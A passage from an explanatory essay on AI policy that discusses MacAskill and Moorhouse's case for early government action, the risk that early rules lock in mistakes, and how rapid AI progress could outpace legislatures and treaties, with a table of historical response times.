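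MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to give officials access to AI advice sooner, for example by changing slow purchasing rules and building systems secure enough for classified work. Having that advice even a few months earlier could be valuable if events are moving quickly.

### Early rules can preserve mistakes

The best argument against acting early is that the first rules may be wrong and very hard to change. Congress chose capital as the trigger for prompt corrective action in 1991 and has kept it despite 35 years of criticism. The law on nuclear waste still names Yucca Mountain, which the government stopped developing in 2010. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last major international agreement on outer space has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and that early laws and technical standards still shape the internet. Their examples show that an early rule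 can do lasting good, but a bad one could last just as long.

Legislators can reduce this risk by setting the procedure in law and leaving the details open. A law could require independent tests and let a regulator choose and replace them. It could also expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it, but an expiry date gives opponents an easy chance to end a good measure. Congress had to approve OTA's funding each year, and it closed the office through a single budget decision, although the law that established it remained.

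The risk of locking in a mistake also depends on the measure. Requirements to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and keep records are easy to correct, and they produce the evidence needed for later rules. Detailed technical standards are riskier because companies build their products around them and then resist changes.

### If decades of change take a few years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of using it about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers that companies could run would grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They accept that fields which need slow experiments would speed up less. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that society would change nearly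 so fast, because people and organisations limit the pace.

That bottleneck would slow responses too. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if technology moved ten times faster and people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The table shows how much technical change, measured at today's pace, would occur in the time some past steps took.

| Step | Time taken | Equivalent technical change at ten times the speed |
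|---|---|---|
| Law to rescue banks, after Lehman's bankruptcy | 18 days | 6 months |
| A long OTA study | 18 months | 15 years |
| Montreal Protocol, after the first warning | 13 years | 130 years |
| International debris guidelines, after the 1978 paper | 24 years | 240 years |

Scientists reported the ozone hole 11 years after the first warning, and the treaty followed about two years later. If the damage had come ten times faster but the treaty had still come about 13 years after the warning, it would have followed the discovery of the hole by about 12 years.

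Rapid AI progress would most weaken responses that need a new decision at each step. Members of a treaty who meet once a year would face a decade's worth of change between meetings. Automatic triggers and powers granted in advance would work better because they need fewer decisions, but a threshold set for slow progress would be far too high. A mistake in the rule would also do more damage before anyone corrected it.

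AI could help governments work faster by drafting rules, monitoring compliance or finding terms that rival countries could accept. But governments would then depend on the same kind of system they were trying to control, so before the pace of change increased, they would need to find out which systems they could trust.
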